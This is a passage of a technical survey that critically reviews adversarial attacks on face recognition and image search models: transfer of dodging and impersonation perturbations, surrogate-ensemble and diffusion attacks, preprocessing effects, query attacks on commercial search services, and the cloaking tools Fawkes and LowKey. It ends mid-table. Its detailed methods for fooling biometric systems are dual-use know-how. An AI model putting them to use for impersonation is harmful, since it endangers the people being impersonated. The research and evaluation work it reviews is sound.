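At the smaller budget, 4/255, impersonation unexpectedly transferred better than dodging to two of the three targets, the two with the lower thresholds. At a low threshold, dodging has to rotate the embedding a long way, which this budget often can't do, while impersonation needs a smaller rotation. Doubling the budget increases the rotation, and dodging catches up on all three targets and overtakes impersonation on ResNet-50. Impersonation gains less because a larger rotation doesn't correct a wrong direction.

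Li and Shao also made perturbations at 4/255 using three surrogates together: MobileFace, ArcFace and a 50-layer network trained with an ordinary classification loss. The table lists the baseline's results on the other six models, ordered by threshold.

| Target | Threshold | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV1 | 0.19 | 58% | 78% |
| CosFace-IR | 0.22 | 61% | 82% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.23 | 57% | 57% |
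| CosFace | 0.25 | 46% | 45% |
| SphereFace | 0.35 | 55% | 49% |
| SphereFace-IR | 0.36 | 66% | 61% |

Impersonation scores about 20 points higher than dodging on the two targets with the lowest thresholds. The two are level on targets with middle thresholds, and dodging scores 5 to 7 points higher on those with the highest. This is the pattern expected from the geometry, but six targets are too few to prove a rule, and the thresholds come from another paper.

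With a single surrogate and the usual budget of 8/255, dodging succeeds clearly more often than impersonation. The next table gives the baseline's success rates, averaged over all 12 pairings of different models within each of the three groups that Li and Shao tested.

| Group of models | Dodging | Impersonation | Pairings where dodging led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different networks, different losses | 70% | 48% | 12 of 12 |
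| Different networks, same loss | 83% | 77% | 9 of 12 |
| Same network, different losses | 96% | 81% | 11 of 12 |

The four exceptions all had targets with thresholds of about 0.22 or lower. The table also shows that transfer depends on what the models share. Fewer than half of the impersonations worked between models that had only their task in common, compared with four-fifths between models built on the same 50-layer network. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used each of their 15 models in turn as the surrogate. Perturbations transferred well within a family of architectures and between models trained with similar angular losses. FaceNet, which has a different architecture and a triplet loss, was the worst surrogate.

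### Which pairs, and how similar they were to begin with

The two success rates in such tables come from different pairs of photos, since dodging needs pairs of the same person and impersonation needs pairs of strangers. The choice of pairs can therefore change either rate even if the attack stays the same. Two photos of one person taken years apart may start just above the match threshold, where almost any perturbation is enough for dodging. Two strangers of the same age, sex and build may start just below it, which makes impersonation easier.

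Some source photos match another person's face before any attack. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, set each model's threshold to accept 1% of strangers. For each of two photo collections, they chose five target people and assigned 200 source photos to each target. Before any attack, the share of sources that matched their target ranged from 0.8% on FaceNet to 13.6% on MobileFace, both with photos from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. With only five targets, one person whose face matches many others can move the rate for the whole collection by several percentage points.

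The usual formula for the success rate includes pairs the model would have misjudged without the attack. Yang and colleagues, for example, count every pair whose outcome is wrong after the attack. This matters little on LFW, where their models judge at least 98% of clean pairs correctly, but an impersonation rate of 20% on the celebrity portraits would be much weaker evidence that the attack worked on MobileFace than on FaceNet.

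A single transfer score can hide the same differences. *StyleAT* (2026) divides the success rate on unseen models by the rate on the surrogate, so 1 means perfect transfer. Li and Shao's baseline for dodging at 8/255 scores 0.91 when made on MobileFace and 0.59 when made on FaceNet. But they tested the attacks from each surrogate on a different group of targets, so the gap could reflect the targets as much as the surrogates.

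### Impersonating the victim without hiding the attacker

An image that moves into a classifier's target class necessarily leaves its original class. Face verification compares a photo with each person separately, so one photo can match two people. Suppose the attacker's and the victim's embeddings are 90 degrees apart and the cosine similarity threshold for a match is 0.3. As the perturbed photo's embedding moves directly from the attacker's to the victim's, the photo starts to match the victim after about 17 degrees and stops matching the attacker after about 73, so it matches both in between.

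Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024; a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who studied ranking attacks) tested whether face recognition systems still recognise the attacker in images made for impersonation, in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*. The perturbation budget was 10/255, and each model's threshold accepted 0.1% of strangers. Across seven attacks, three surrogate models and two photo collections, only 0% to 18% of the images escaped recognition as the attacker on unseen models.

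A second paper from the same group, *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2024), gives the impersonation rates for the same surrogate, photos and settings. The table combines the two papers' results for perturbations made on MobileFace and tested on LFW photos.

| Attack | IR152 matches the victim | IR152 loses the attacker | FaceNet matches the victim | FaceNet loses the attacker |
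|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input diversity | 18.4% | 2.2% | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Block transformations | 15.7% | 1.0% | 26.7% | 10.6% |
| Feature dropout | 7.0% | 0.2% | 11.9% | 1.5% |

On MobileFace itself, these attacks stopped the photo from matching the attacker in 98% to 99.6% of cases. With full access to the model, the attack continues until the model's representation of the photo is almost the same as the victim's, far past the points where the photo starts matching the victim and stops matching the attacker. On an unseen model, the representation changes less, and the photo may match the victim while still matching the attacker.

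This is compatible with the experiments in which dodging transferred better, because the images here were never optimised to dodge and the dodging test is stricter. It compares each adversarial image with the attacker's own original photo, so the cosine similarity starts at 1. Li and Shao compared two different photos of the same person, which start further apart.

A photo altered to match a victim may still match the attacker. This matters in a one-to-many search, where the attacker's name could appear among the candidates beside the victim's, but not when unlocking a stolen phone. The obvious way to match the victim while avoiding a match to the attacker is to minimise a weighted sum of the distance to the victim and the negative distance from the attacker. Zhou and colleagues found that the two goals compete for the same perturbation budget, so putting more weight on one weakened the other.

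Adv-Pruning works in three stages. It first computes a perturbation using a weighted sum of the impersonation and dodging objectives. It then sorts the changes to individual colour values by size and resets the smallest ones to zero (the smallest fifth in one test). These changes have the least influence on the embedding, so the impersonation should still work. Finally, it fills those positions with new changes, computed with more weight on dodging.

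Resetting the smallest fifth lowered the average impersonation rate on unseen models only from 26.0% to 25.4%, while resetting a random fifth lowered it to 15.1%. After the last stage, 32.5% of the images escaped recognition as the attacker on FaceNet, compared with 18.2% for the original attack, and the impersonation rate was 26.3%. On IR152, the share that escaped rose only from 2.2% to 5.4%. The method partly achieves both goals, but most of the transferred impersonations would still be recognized as the attacker.

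### Dropout, masks and attention

Attackers who have only one surrogate try to keep the perturbation from depending on that network's peculiarities. Zhong and Deng used feature dropout, which randomly disables outputs of the convolutional layers, and more than doubled transfer between four networks of one architecture. Dropout has helped less when the models are less similar. When Zhou and colleagues used MobileFace as the surrogate, it raised the impersonation rate only from 5.3% to 7.0% on IR152 and from 7.5% to 11.9% on FaceNet. Input diversity, which randomly transforms the image at each step, reached 18.4% on IR152 and 32.9% on FaceNet.

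Later methods build on the observation that face models rely on different parts of a face. Yang and colleagues mapped the regions that most influenced each model and found that they varied between models, whereas ordinary image classifiers tend to rely on similar regions. A perturbation that disrupts the eye region may therefore fail on a model that relies on the nose. To address this, their landmark-guided cutout blanks four 7-by-7-pixel squares around randomly chosen facial landmarks at each step, so that the surrogate has to use other parts of the face and the attack has to disrupt those as well.

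Li and Shao object that a face with holes in it is a poor guide to how another model sees a whole face. Their attention-aggregated attack collects the regions from the attack itself. It has two steps:

1. Run the ordinary momentum attack for N steps. At each step k, record the gradient of the similarity s with respect to the feature map h_k, the output of a layer in the middle of the network. The gradient shows which features the match currently depends on. Add up the gradients:

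$$I=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial s(x_k,r)}{\partial h_k}$$

2. Discard that perturbation and start again from the clean photo. For dodging, minimise the sum of the feature map's values, each weighted by the matching entry of I.

The first step is useful because the gradient shifts between regions of the face during an attack. Suppose the surrogate relies on the eyes at first. Once the perturbation has damaged them, the match depends more on the mouth, and the gradient moves there. An ordinary attack follows this shift and may neglect the eyes. The fixed weights in I cover both regions, so every step of the second attack perturbs both. Li and Shao interpret the shifting regions as an imitation of how other models would process the face, but they support this only with pictures of the gradients for a few faces and do not measure overlap with other models.

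The table shows success rates at 8/255, averaged over the 12 pairings of FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, the group whose models differ in both network and loss.

| Attack | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 70% | 48% |
| With landmark-guided cutout | 72% | 50% |
| With input diversity | 75% | 52% |
| Attention-aggregated | 76% | 53% |
| Attention-aggregated with input diversity | 81% | 58% |

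Aggregating attention gains 5 or 6 points, barely more than random image transformations alone, but the gains add up when the two are combined. No method closes the 22 to 24 point gap between dodging and impersonation. Making the attack cover more of the face seems to help about equally with pushing an embedding away and with moving it to a chosen point.

### Growing a family of surrogates from one model

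Diverse parameters augmentation, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, produces much larger gains. Attackers usually have one set of public weights, and developers seldom release the classification layer they used in training. Zhou and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate on a public set of face photos with a new random classification layer, once starting from the public weights and once from entirely random ones. They save copies of the network at regular intervals during both runs and use all the copies, together with the original model, as surrogates.

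The second stage makes each copy harder to fool. At every step after the first, the method adds a small change to the copy's internal feature maps in the direction that increases the attacker's loss, the opposite of what the image perturbation is trying to do. With ω for the feature map of a chosen layer, η for the size of the change and L for the attacker's average loss over all copies,

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\omega}L\big)$$

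The image perturbation then has to overcome this resistance in every copy at once. Zhou and colleagues compare this to training a network on hard examples, which helps it cope with new data. Here the perturbation has to generalise, and the models serve as its training data.

All the perturbations were made on MobileFace, with a budget of 10/255 and 200 steps. Impersonation of LFW photos was measured at a threshold that accepts 0.1% of pairs of different people.

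| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model only | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
| Input diversity | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
| Original model and the final copy of each run | 20.3% | 86.7% | 33.6% |
| All saved copies | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% |
| All saved copies, made harder to fool | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

Adding the copies from earlier in training to the original model and the two final copies doubled the success rate on FaceNet. A half-trained network recognises faces poorly but evidently makes a useful surrogate, perhaps because it has learned general facial features and not yet the finer ones that differ between models. Making the copies harder to fool then almost doubled the rate on IR152.

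The comparison favours the new method because most of the competing attacks used a single frozen MobileFace, while the new method used a collection of networks and an additional training set of faces. Some of the gain must come from the extra models and data. The closest competitor, LGV, also retrains its surrogate, but it reached only 4.8% on IR152 and 19.6% on IRSE50. Those results are worse than using the original model with no retraining, so LGV is a weak baseline. An ordinary attack on the same number of independently trained public models would be a fairer one.

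### Repainting the face with a diffusion model

The attacks described so far limit the change to each pixel. Others use image generators to redraw the face, on the theory that changes to its shape and shading will affect every model in the same way. Ahmadieh and Karimian build theirs on Stable Diffusion, a public generator that produces images by removing noise step by step.

For each pair of source and target faces, the method trains a small LoRA adapter on top of the generator. In each training step, noise is added to a compressed version of the source photo, the generator removes it, and the result is blended with the original outside a mask over the face. Surrogate face models then compare the result with the target person. Training updates only the adapter and runs for 65 steps, and one image takes about a minute and a half on a data-centre graphics processor.

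The central term in the loss, over K surrogate models, is

$$L_{id}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[(\tau_k+\Delta)-s_k\big]_+$$

where s_k is the similarity to the target person in surrogate k, τ_k is that model's threshold and Δ is a safety margin. A surrogate stops contributing once it accepts the match with room to spare, which leaves the optimisation free to work on the others. A further term penalises similarity to the source person above a set level. It addresses the problem of photos that match both people, though the reported success rate counts only matches to the target.

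Ahmadieh and Karimian tested four models, using the other three as surrogates for each target. The table shows impersonation rates with and without the attack for portraits from CelebA-HQ and from FFHQ, which is a set of photos from the web.

| Target | FFHQ, no attack | FFHQ, attack | CelebA-HQ, no attack | CelebA-HQ, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 3.2% | 88.8% | 2.1% | 90.6% |
| IRSE50 | 2.2% | 94.6% | 5.6% | 94.8% |
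| MobileFace | 4.9% | 95.4% | 13.6% | 96.2% |
| FaceNet | 2.1% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 63.4% |

The average is 85.9%, but the result on FaceNet is more than 30 points below those on the two easiest targets. An earlier diffusion attack, DiffAIM, did slightly better on FaceNet (68.2% and 64.1%) and worse on the other three. FaceNet also differed most from the other models in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

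These rates are not comparable with the 67.7% and 90.8% for diverse parameters augmentation. The threshold here accepts ten times as many strangers, the attack used three surrogate models instead of one family derived from MobileFace, and it could change each pixel by any amount. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 10 on the 0 to 255 scale across the picture, as large as the maximum allowed in the other experiments. Zhou and colleagues exclude attacks of this kind from their comparisons for that reason.

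*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports a related attack that uses one target model's outputs to generate a face, and the resulting images also worked on a second model. Generated faces may transfer well partly because the generator has made the person look more like the victim. If so, some of the success is closer to a good disguise than to an adversarial perturbation. Asking people whether the attacked photo still shows the original person would distinguish the two, which measures of image quality can't do.

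### What the laboratory models have in common

FaceNet, ArcFace, MobileFace and a few residual networks recur in these tables from paper to paper, as surrogates in some experiments and targets in others. Wei and colleagues describe ArcFace as the most widely used recogniser in research on concealing faces. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) also used ArcFace to make the forehead patch they printed and wore, and they tested its transfer on FaceNet.

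All 15 open models in Yang and colleagues' benchmark are convolutional networks. Eleven were trained with one of two closely related angular losses, and five use the same 50-layer network. Their developers trained them on public collections of celebrity photos, or at least made the models public. A company's system may use a transformer, a private training set and an unpublished loss. A success rate averaged over public models therefore measures transfer between similar models, and results on the least similar ones are a better guide to transfer to an unknown system. Averages also hide large differences between targets. In the plain attack by Zhou and colleagues, MobileFace perturbations fooled IRSE50 in 73.4% of cases and FaceNet in 7.5%.

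The photos are just as uniform. LFW, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ contain mostly clear pictures, many of them of well-known people, some of whom may also appear in the training sets of both models. In the benchmark, the attacker also perturbs a face that software has already cropped and aligned, and the target model receives it in that form, whereas a real system does its own cropping.

The match thresholds are the least realistic part of these experiments. They are set to accept one stranger in 100 or one in 1,000, or to give the best accuracy on LFW, whereas NIST's one-to-one test has a default of one in a million. With random vectors in 512 dimensions, the cosine needed to match would be 0.10 at one in 100 and 0.21 at one in a million. Real strangers' embeddings are more alike than random vectors, so the actual thresholds are higher, but they also rise as fewer strangers are accepted. Impersonation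 would therefore probably succeed less often against a strict system than in the laboratory, and dodging more often.

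## Tests on commercial services and through full processing pipelines

A deployed system crops and resizes each image and often decodes it from a compressed file, and each step can change the pixel values the attacker chose. Some experiments measure the effect of each step separately on known networks. Others test perturbed images on search engines and face recognition services whose networks outsiders can't inspect.

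In the controlled experiments, a mismatch in image size or face detector can more than halve the attack's effect, even when the attacker has the exact network. The test on Google Images found a large change in results, but it had no control, so it is unclear how much of the change the perturbation caused. The most successful attacks on services used the services' own answers, so they are not evidence of transfer.

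### Image size

Landmark retrieval models accept photos of many sizes. A universal perturbation is a grid of fixed size, so the attacker must resize it to fit each photo. In the 2018 landmark experiments by Li and colleagues, optimising at a single size produced a much weaker attack than optimising at random sizes. The table shows the average drop rate for each range of sizes, for the AlexNet and VGG-16 models with generalised-mean pooling.

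| Image size during optimisation (pixels) | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 362 only | 17% | 26% |
| 1,024 only | 25% | 30% |
| 768 to 1,024 | 39% | 42% |
| 512 to 1,024 | 51% | 55% |
| 256 to 1,024 | 57% | 64% |
| 128 to 1,024 | 53% | 62% |

The attacker had full access to the target in every row, so the differences come from the handling of image size. The weakest attack used 362 pixels, which an attacker might naturally choose because the target models were trained at that size. Stretching a pattern from 362 to 1,024 pixels widens a two-pixel stripe to almost six, and filters that respond to fine stripes may no longer respond to it. Random sizes favour patterns that work at several scales.

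Li and colleagues added the perturbation after resizing the photo. A search engine that shrinks an already perturbed photo is closer to the case in which Tolias and colleagues' disguised queries lost 5 to 21 points of mAP.

### A different face detector

Face recognition systems first run a detector, which draws a box around the face. To test the effect of this step, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) used the same ArcFace network for the attack and the target and varied only the image preparation (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*).

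Croft and colleagues perturbed 3,000 celebrity portraits, ten for each of 300 people, so that the network would no longer match them to a clean photo of the same person. They used three attacks: the momentum attack, LowKey (which also blurs the photo during the optimisation) and TIP-IM (which pulls the embedding towards other people's faces and randomly rotates the photo). The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the first two and 12/255 for TIP-IM. They set the match threshold separately for each way of preparing the image, so that it accepted 5% of strangers.

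The table shows LowKey's success rates for seven open-source detectors, with the attacker's detector in the rows and the target's in the columns.

| Attacker's detector | MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | MediaPipe | YOLOv8 | CenterFace | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 96% | 47% | 83% | 48% |
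| MediaPipe | 57% | 22% | 99% | 100% | 53% | 85% | 54% |
| YOLOv8 | 100% | 67% | 95% | 96% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| CenterFace | 58% | 22% | 80% | 84% | 51% | 100% | 53% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 95% | 96% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

All three attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time when the detectors matched. When they differed, LowKey's average success rate was 91% to 93% for four of the attacker's detectors but only 58% to 62% when the attacker used Dlib, MediaPipe or CenterFace. TIP-IM, with its larger budget and random rotations, never fell below 51%.

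Perturbations made with OpenCV's boxes worked well with every other detector, but those made with other detectors were least successful against OpenCV. This pattern would arise if OpenCV's box covered more of the photo. An attack changes only the pixels inside its own box, so a perturbation made for a large box also covers the smaller boxes within it, while one made for a small box covers only part of a larger one. Croft and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they measured how much the boxes overlap. With CenterFace as the attacker's detector, overlap accounted for only about 15% of the variation in how much the attacks weakened.

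The low rates against OpenCV also reflect the threshold. When the attacker used MTCNN, the average cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed versions of a photo was 0.39 with OpenCV as the target's detector and 0.56 with Dlib. The perturbation therefore moved the embedding further in the OpenCV system, yet the success rate was 66% there and 96% with Dlib. The OpenCV system probably had a much lower similarity threshold, which makes dodging harder.

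### Resizing and detecting the face again

The method of shrinking the crop mattered much less than the detector. Croft and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps single pixels and discards the rest, and bilinear, bicubic and area resizing, which combine neighbouring pixels. Changing the target's method altered the similarity between a photo's clean and perturbed versions by at most 0.12.

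The paper concludes that the attacker's choice of resizing method has no effect on success, but one result doesn't fit. When the attacker used nearest-neighbour resizing with the momentum attack, the similarity stayed between 0.87 and 0.99, so the embedding had hardly moved. With the other three resizing methods, it was between −0.16 and −0.09.

Shrinking a face 560 pixels wide to ArcFace's 112 pixels by nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel in 25, so the attacker's gradient is zero for the other 24. A system that averages neighbouring pixels then dilutes the perturbation. This may explain why the attack failed against the other three resizing methods, but it does not explain the similarity of 0.87 when the target also used nearest-neighbour resizing.

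In these tests, the face box for each perturbed photo came from the clean original. A real system runs its detector on the perturbed photo, and the perturbation can shift the box. Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN on the perturbed photos and found that the new boxes overlapped the old ones by 93% to 94%. This small shift raised the similarity from −0.58 to −0.30 for LowKey and from −0.16 to 0 for the momentum attack, but barely changed it for TIP-IM. These attacks would probably still have succeeded, since photos of different people often have a similarity near zero, but a weaker transferred perturbation might have failed.

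Croft and colleagues then optimised each perturbation over nine versions of the processing at once: five face crops from different detectors and four resized copies. With MTCNN as the starting detector, this raised LowKey's success rate against OpenCV from 66% to 90%, and the momentum attack's from 69% to 89%. However, the detectors used for optimisation came from the same software library as the seven test detectors, so the attacker may have optimised against the target's detector. Leaving that detector out of the optimisation would better test how well the method works against an unknown system.

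They report an image quality of about 12.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 60 on the 0 to 255 scale, but their stated limits of 8 and 12 should give at least 26.5 decibels. They may have calculated the quality on another scale, but if not, the perturbations were much larger than stated, and the success rates are not typical of a budget of 8/255. The study used photos aligned in advance, so it doesn't test alignment, and it doesn't test file compression either.

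### A search engine with no list of correct answers

Li and colleagues also tested their universal perturbation on Google Images. They picked 100 photos at random from the Oxford and Paris landmark collections and submitted each with and without the perturbation. They couldn't calculate mAP because nobody outside Google has a list of the correct results. Instead, they measured the share of results for the clean photo that were missing from the results for the perturbed one, which averaged 62.85%. In one example, the keyword Google suggested for the photo changed from "monochrome" to "tree".

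The perturbation came from a surrogate model and did not use Google's answers, so this is a test of transfer. But the measure doesn't show whether the new results were wrong. For example, a clean photo of Notre-Dame might return ten pictures of the cathedral, and the perturbed photo ten different ones. The search would still have worked, even though none of the original results remained.

The missing control is a bigger problem than the sample size. With 100 photos, the sampling uncertainty is at most about 10 percentage points either way. But Li and colleagues did not measure whether results also change after an ordinary edit or when the same photo is submitted twice. Three extra submissions per photo would have helped: the original again, a copy saved at lower quality, and a copy with random noise of the same size as the perturbation.

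### Random noise on a shopping search

An experiment on JD SnapShop, the image search of a large Chinese online retailer, shows why the noise control matters. Zhou and colleagues, who were studying how to change the order of chosen products, first looked for a suitable perturbation budget. They generated random noise and kept the pattern that best produced the order they wanted, penalizing patterns that pushed any of the products out of the first 50 results. They made 50 attempts at each budget and described what happened to the five products that had originally ranked highest.

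| Budget | Effect on the five products |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | First product seldom moved, others shifted slightly |
| 2/255 | Nearly all stayed in the first 50, with a clear change of order |
| 4/255 | Usually one to three stayed |
| 8/255 | Usually one or none stayed |
| 16/255 | Almost none stayed |

At 8/255, a common budget in transfer experiments, noise computed without a surrogate model removed most of the original top results, even though the selection favoured noise that kept them. If a transferred perturbation also removed most of the top results on this service, that would not be evidence that its computed pattern mattered.

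The type of noise may have contributed. Zhou and colleagues drew the noise on a 32-by-32 grid and enlarged it to the size of the photo. In their laboratory tests on eBay product photos, random search with this coarse noise at 8/255 pushed the top five results down to an average rank of about 86, compared with 13 for noise drawn separately for each pixel.

Zhou and colleagues found Bing's image search less sensitive to small changes than JD's and suggest that Bing may preprocess images differently. A noise test on one service is therefore a poor guide to how another will respond. On Bing they used a perturbation budget of 8/255, and their attack still kept many of the chosen products in the search results.

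Zhou and colleagues also warn that a query's ranking may change between the clean and perturbed submissions because sellers remove products or the company updates its algorithm or database. The researchers don't know whether JD's similarity scores come from one image per product or combine several images and text. Even with a good noise control, a successful attack may therefore reveal little about the embedding model.

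### Face masks and worn patches

*OPOM* (Zhong and Deng, 2022) makes universal perturbations for individual people. A user supplies up to ten photos and receives one pattern, or mask, to add to all later photos. The user doesn't need a new perturbation for each picture, but the mask has to work on unseen photos as well as unseen models.

For an attacker with the person's photos x₁ to xₙ, the method looks for the mask Δ that maximises

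$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a_j\ge 0,\ \sum_j a_j=1}\left\|\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j f(x_j)-f(x_i+\Delta)\right\|$$

The weights a_j mix the embeddings of the clean photos. With two photos, the possible mixtures form the line segment between their embeddings, and the method pushes each masked photo's embedding away from the nearest point on that segment. A new photo of the same person, perhaps taken at an angle between the original two, is likely to have an embedding near the segment. Moving away from the whole segment is therefore safer than moving away from one photo's embedding, which might bring the masked photo's embedding closer to the other's.

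In the laboratory, Zhong and Deng masked the submitted photos and left the gallery photos clean. Each search had one gallery photo of the right person among thousands of strangers, and protection succeeded if someone else ranked first. The main test used 500 ordinary people and 10,000 strangers, and a second used 500 celebrities. The table gives success rates at a budget of 8/255 for masks made on one ArcFace model. The first three results columns are for ordinary people, and the first of them is for GD-UAP, an older universal attack that increases the activity in a network's layers without targeting identity.

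| Target model | GD-UAP | One mask for everyone | Personal mask | Personal mask, celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 3% | 61% | 87% | 70% |
| CosFace | 1% | 45% | 77% | 56% |
| SFace | 1% | 49% | 83% | 64% |
| MobileNet | 3% | 46% | 71% | 58% |
| SENet | 2% | 48% | 79% | 62% |
| Inception-ResNet | 2% | 27% | 63% | 45% |

GD-UAP used the same budget and photos of the same people, so its low rates are a rough control. The personal mask worked much better, but about half the celebrity searches on Inception-ResNet still returned the right person.

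Zhong and Deng also tested masked photos on commercial face services. Their laboratory comparison suggests a useful control for such tests, which is to submit the same photos with a weak pattern such as GD-UAP in place of the mask. If that pattern lowered a service's similarity score just as much, little of the drop could be attributed to the personal mask.

Physical tests add a camera, changing light and a moving head to the pipeline. The forehead patch that Kaznacheev and colleagues wore could change the pixels it covered by any amount, so its results aren't comparable with those of faint perturbations. They tested its transfer on a public network, so the experiment doesn't show whether the patch would fool a commercial system.

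### Attacks that use the service's answers

An attacker who can submit many images doesn't need a perturbation that works the first time. Zhou and colleagues attacked the order of JD's search results without a surrogate model, submitting variations of an image to raise its score on Kendall's τ. This is the share of product pairs in the intended order minus the share in the wrong order, and they counted any pair with a missing product as wrong.

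In one example, the attack reversed the order of the second to fifth products with 200 submissions and a budget of 1/255. The larger tests allowed 100 submissions per image. On JD, the average score across 200 images with ten chosen products each was 0.187, meaning about 59% of pairs were in the desired order, compared with 50% by chance. On Bing, with a budget of 8/255, the average was 0.452 (73% of pairs) for five products, 0.152 for ten, and 0.001 for 25, which is no better than chance. The attack can't reorder products that have exactly the same similarity score, and JD gave many textbooks the same score.

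Zhou and colleagues tested whether this kind of attack transfers. They trained three types of network on small images of clothing, each from two random initializations. The average score was 0.27 to 0.41 on the network used to make the perturbation and between −0.014 and 0.020 on every other network, including the network of the same type with a different initialization. The results on JD and Bing therefore depended on the services' responses.

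*QAIR*, a 2021 attack by Li and colleagues, uses a surrogate and the service's answers to try to remove all of an image's original top results from the new top results, usually the first 16. It scores each attempt using weights that roughly halve with each position. With three results, the weights would be 0.75, 0.25 and 0. An original first result that stays first adds 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56, to the score. If it moves to second, it adds 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19, and if it disappears, it adds nothing. The attack succeeds when the score reaches zero.

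At each step, the attacker uses the surrogate to choose a direction for the perturbation, submits an image moved slightly in that direction, and continues or reverses depending on how the score changes. Li and colleagues tested different sources of directions, with up to 200 submissions per image and a perturbation budget of about 13/255. The first three rows use a simpler score that counts the original results still present.

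| Source of directions | Birds | eBay products | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 48% | 31% |
| ImageNet classifier | 32% | 81% | 78% |
| Copy of the target | 37% | 84% | 84% |
| Copy of the target, weighted score | 69% | 90% | 92% |

A public classifier was almost as useful as a surrogate trained on the target's rankings. This is evidence that some perturbation directions transfer, although the targets, like the landmark models, may have started from ImageNet weights. The attack still had to query the target to choose between each direction and its opposite.

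*QAIR* succeeded on Bing for 98% of 1,000 ImageNet photos, with an average of 33 submissions per photo. The attacker can spread the work of copying the model over many images. The 98% is not directly comparable to the 63% for Google Images, because Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if none of the original top results remain, while the Google test averages the share of missing results. Neither test checks whether the new results are relevant.

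*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* also describes one of these attacks. It is non-adaptive in that the attacker chooses all the images to submit before seeing any answers. The answers still help determine the final face, so only the test on a second model measures transfer.

Even repeated attempts with transferred images can blur this distinction. If each image has a 10% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 has about an 88% chance of at least one success. Experimenters should therefore report every attempt. Someone who alters a photo before posting it online can't retry in this way, because the face recognition systems that later collect it may not exist yet.

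## Protected face photos re-tested against later models

People use photo cloaking tools to perturb their photos before posting them, so that any system that collects the photos will fail to recognise a new, unaltered photo of the same person. The perturbation has to work on today's models and on every model that anyone later applies to the photos.

Fawkes and LowKey, two tools for protecting face photos from recognition, worked well in their developers' tests, including on commercial services. In 2021, other researchers found that Fawkes failed on several models and LowKey on one, and that a model trained on the tools' output resisted both. These results are good evidence that the protection is fragile, but weaker evidence that it fades with time, because some of the models that resisted the tools were no newer than the tools.

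### Fawkes: misleading a model trained on the photos

In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) assume that a company collects photos, labels them with names and trains a model to recognise those people. To save work, the company may keep an existing embedding model and train only a new classification layer on top. If every labelled photo of Alice is embedded in the wrong place, the new layer learns to link her name to that place. A clean photo of her then falls outside the region labelled "Alice", and the model returns someone else's name.

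Fawkes first compares Alice's photos with those of randomly chosen people from a public dataset and picks a person T whose embeddings are very different from hers. For each of her photos x, it takes a photo x_T of that person and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

$$\|\Phi(x_T)-\Phi(x+\delta)\|+\lambda\max(|\delta|-\rho,\,0)$$

where Φ is the surrogate model, |δ| is a measure of visible difference, ρ is the limit on that difference and λ is the penalty for exceeding it. The company's model doesn't need to include T. Alice's clean photos only have to be closer to some other person in the model than to her cloaked photos. Protection was therefore weaker when the model covered few people. It was 68% with two people and over 99% with more than six, where the protection rate is the share of a user's clean photos that the system fails to identify.

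Shan and colleagues trained four embedding models, using two architectures and two datasets. Protection was perfect when the user and the company used the same model, but weaker when they used different ones. Shan's team then trained the users' models further on perturbed images (adversarial training), which raised protection to 95–100% for every pairing.

They also uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one co-author to three commercial services and tested the services on 32 clean photos. When the uploaded photos had no cloaks, all three services recognised every test photo. The table gives the protection rates.

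| Service | Cloak from an ordinary surrogate | Cloak from a hardened surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

The perfect scores are based on 32 photos of one person, so they don't show how protection varies between people.

### LowKey: separating a gallery photo from a clean probe

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, assume that the operator uses a fixed embedding model and searches a gallery for the photos closest to a probe. Nobody trains on the user's photos, so there is no classification layer to mislead. LowKey instead has to move the gallery photo's embedding away from those of future clean photos of the same person. It doesn't have those photos, so it pushes the embedding away from that of the original photo. Apart from a scaling of each model's term, it maximises

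$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(x'))\|^2+\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(G(x')))\|^2\Big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

Here x is the original photo, x′ is the altered one, and f₁ to f_n are the surrogates, which are four 152-layer face models. A finds, aligns and resizes the face, G blurs the altered photo, and LPIPS measures visible change. The blur favours coarse patterns, which survive smoothing better than fine ones. There is no fixed limit on how much an individual pixel can change.

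Cherepanova and colleagues protected the gallery photos of 100 of the 530 celebrities in the FaceScrub collection. They also re-tested Fawkes with its developers' code at the strongest setting. For the Amazon test, they added a million photos of strangers to the gallery. The table gives the share of clean probes for which the service found the right person.

| Service and results checked | Unprotected gallery | Fawkes | LowKey |
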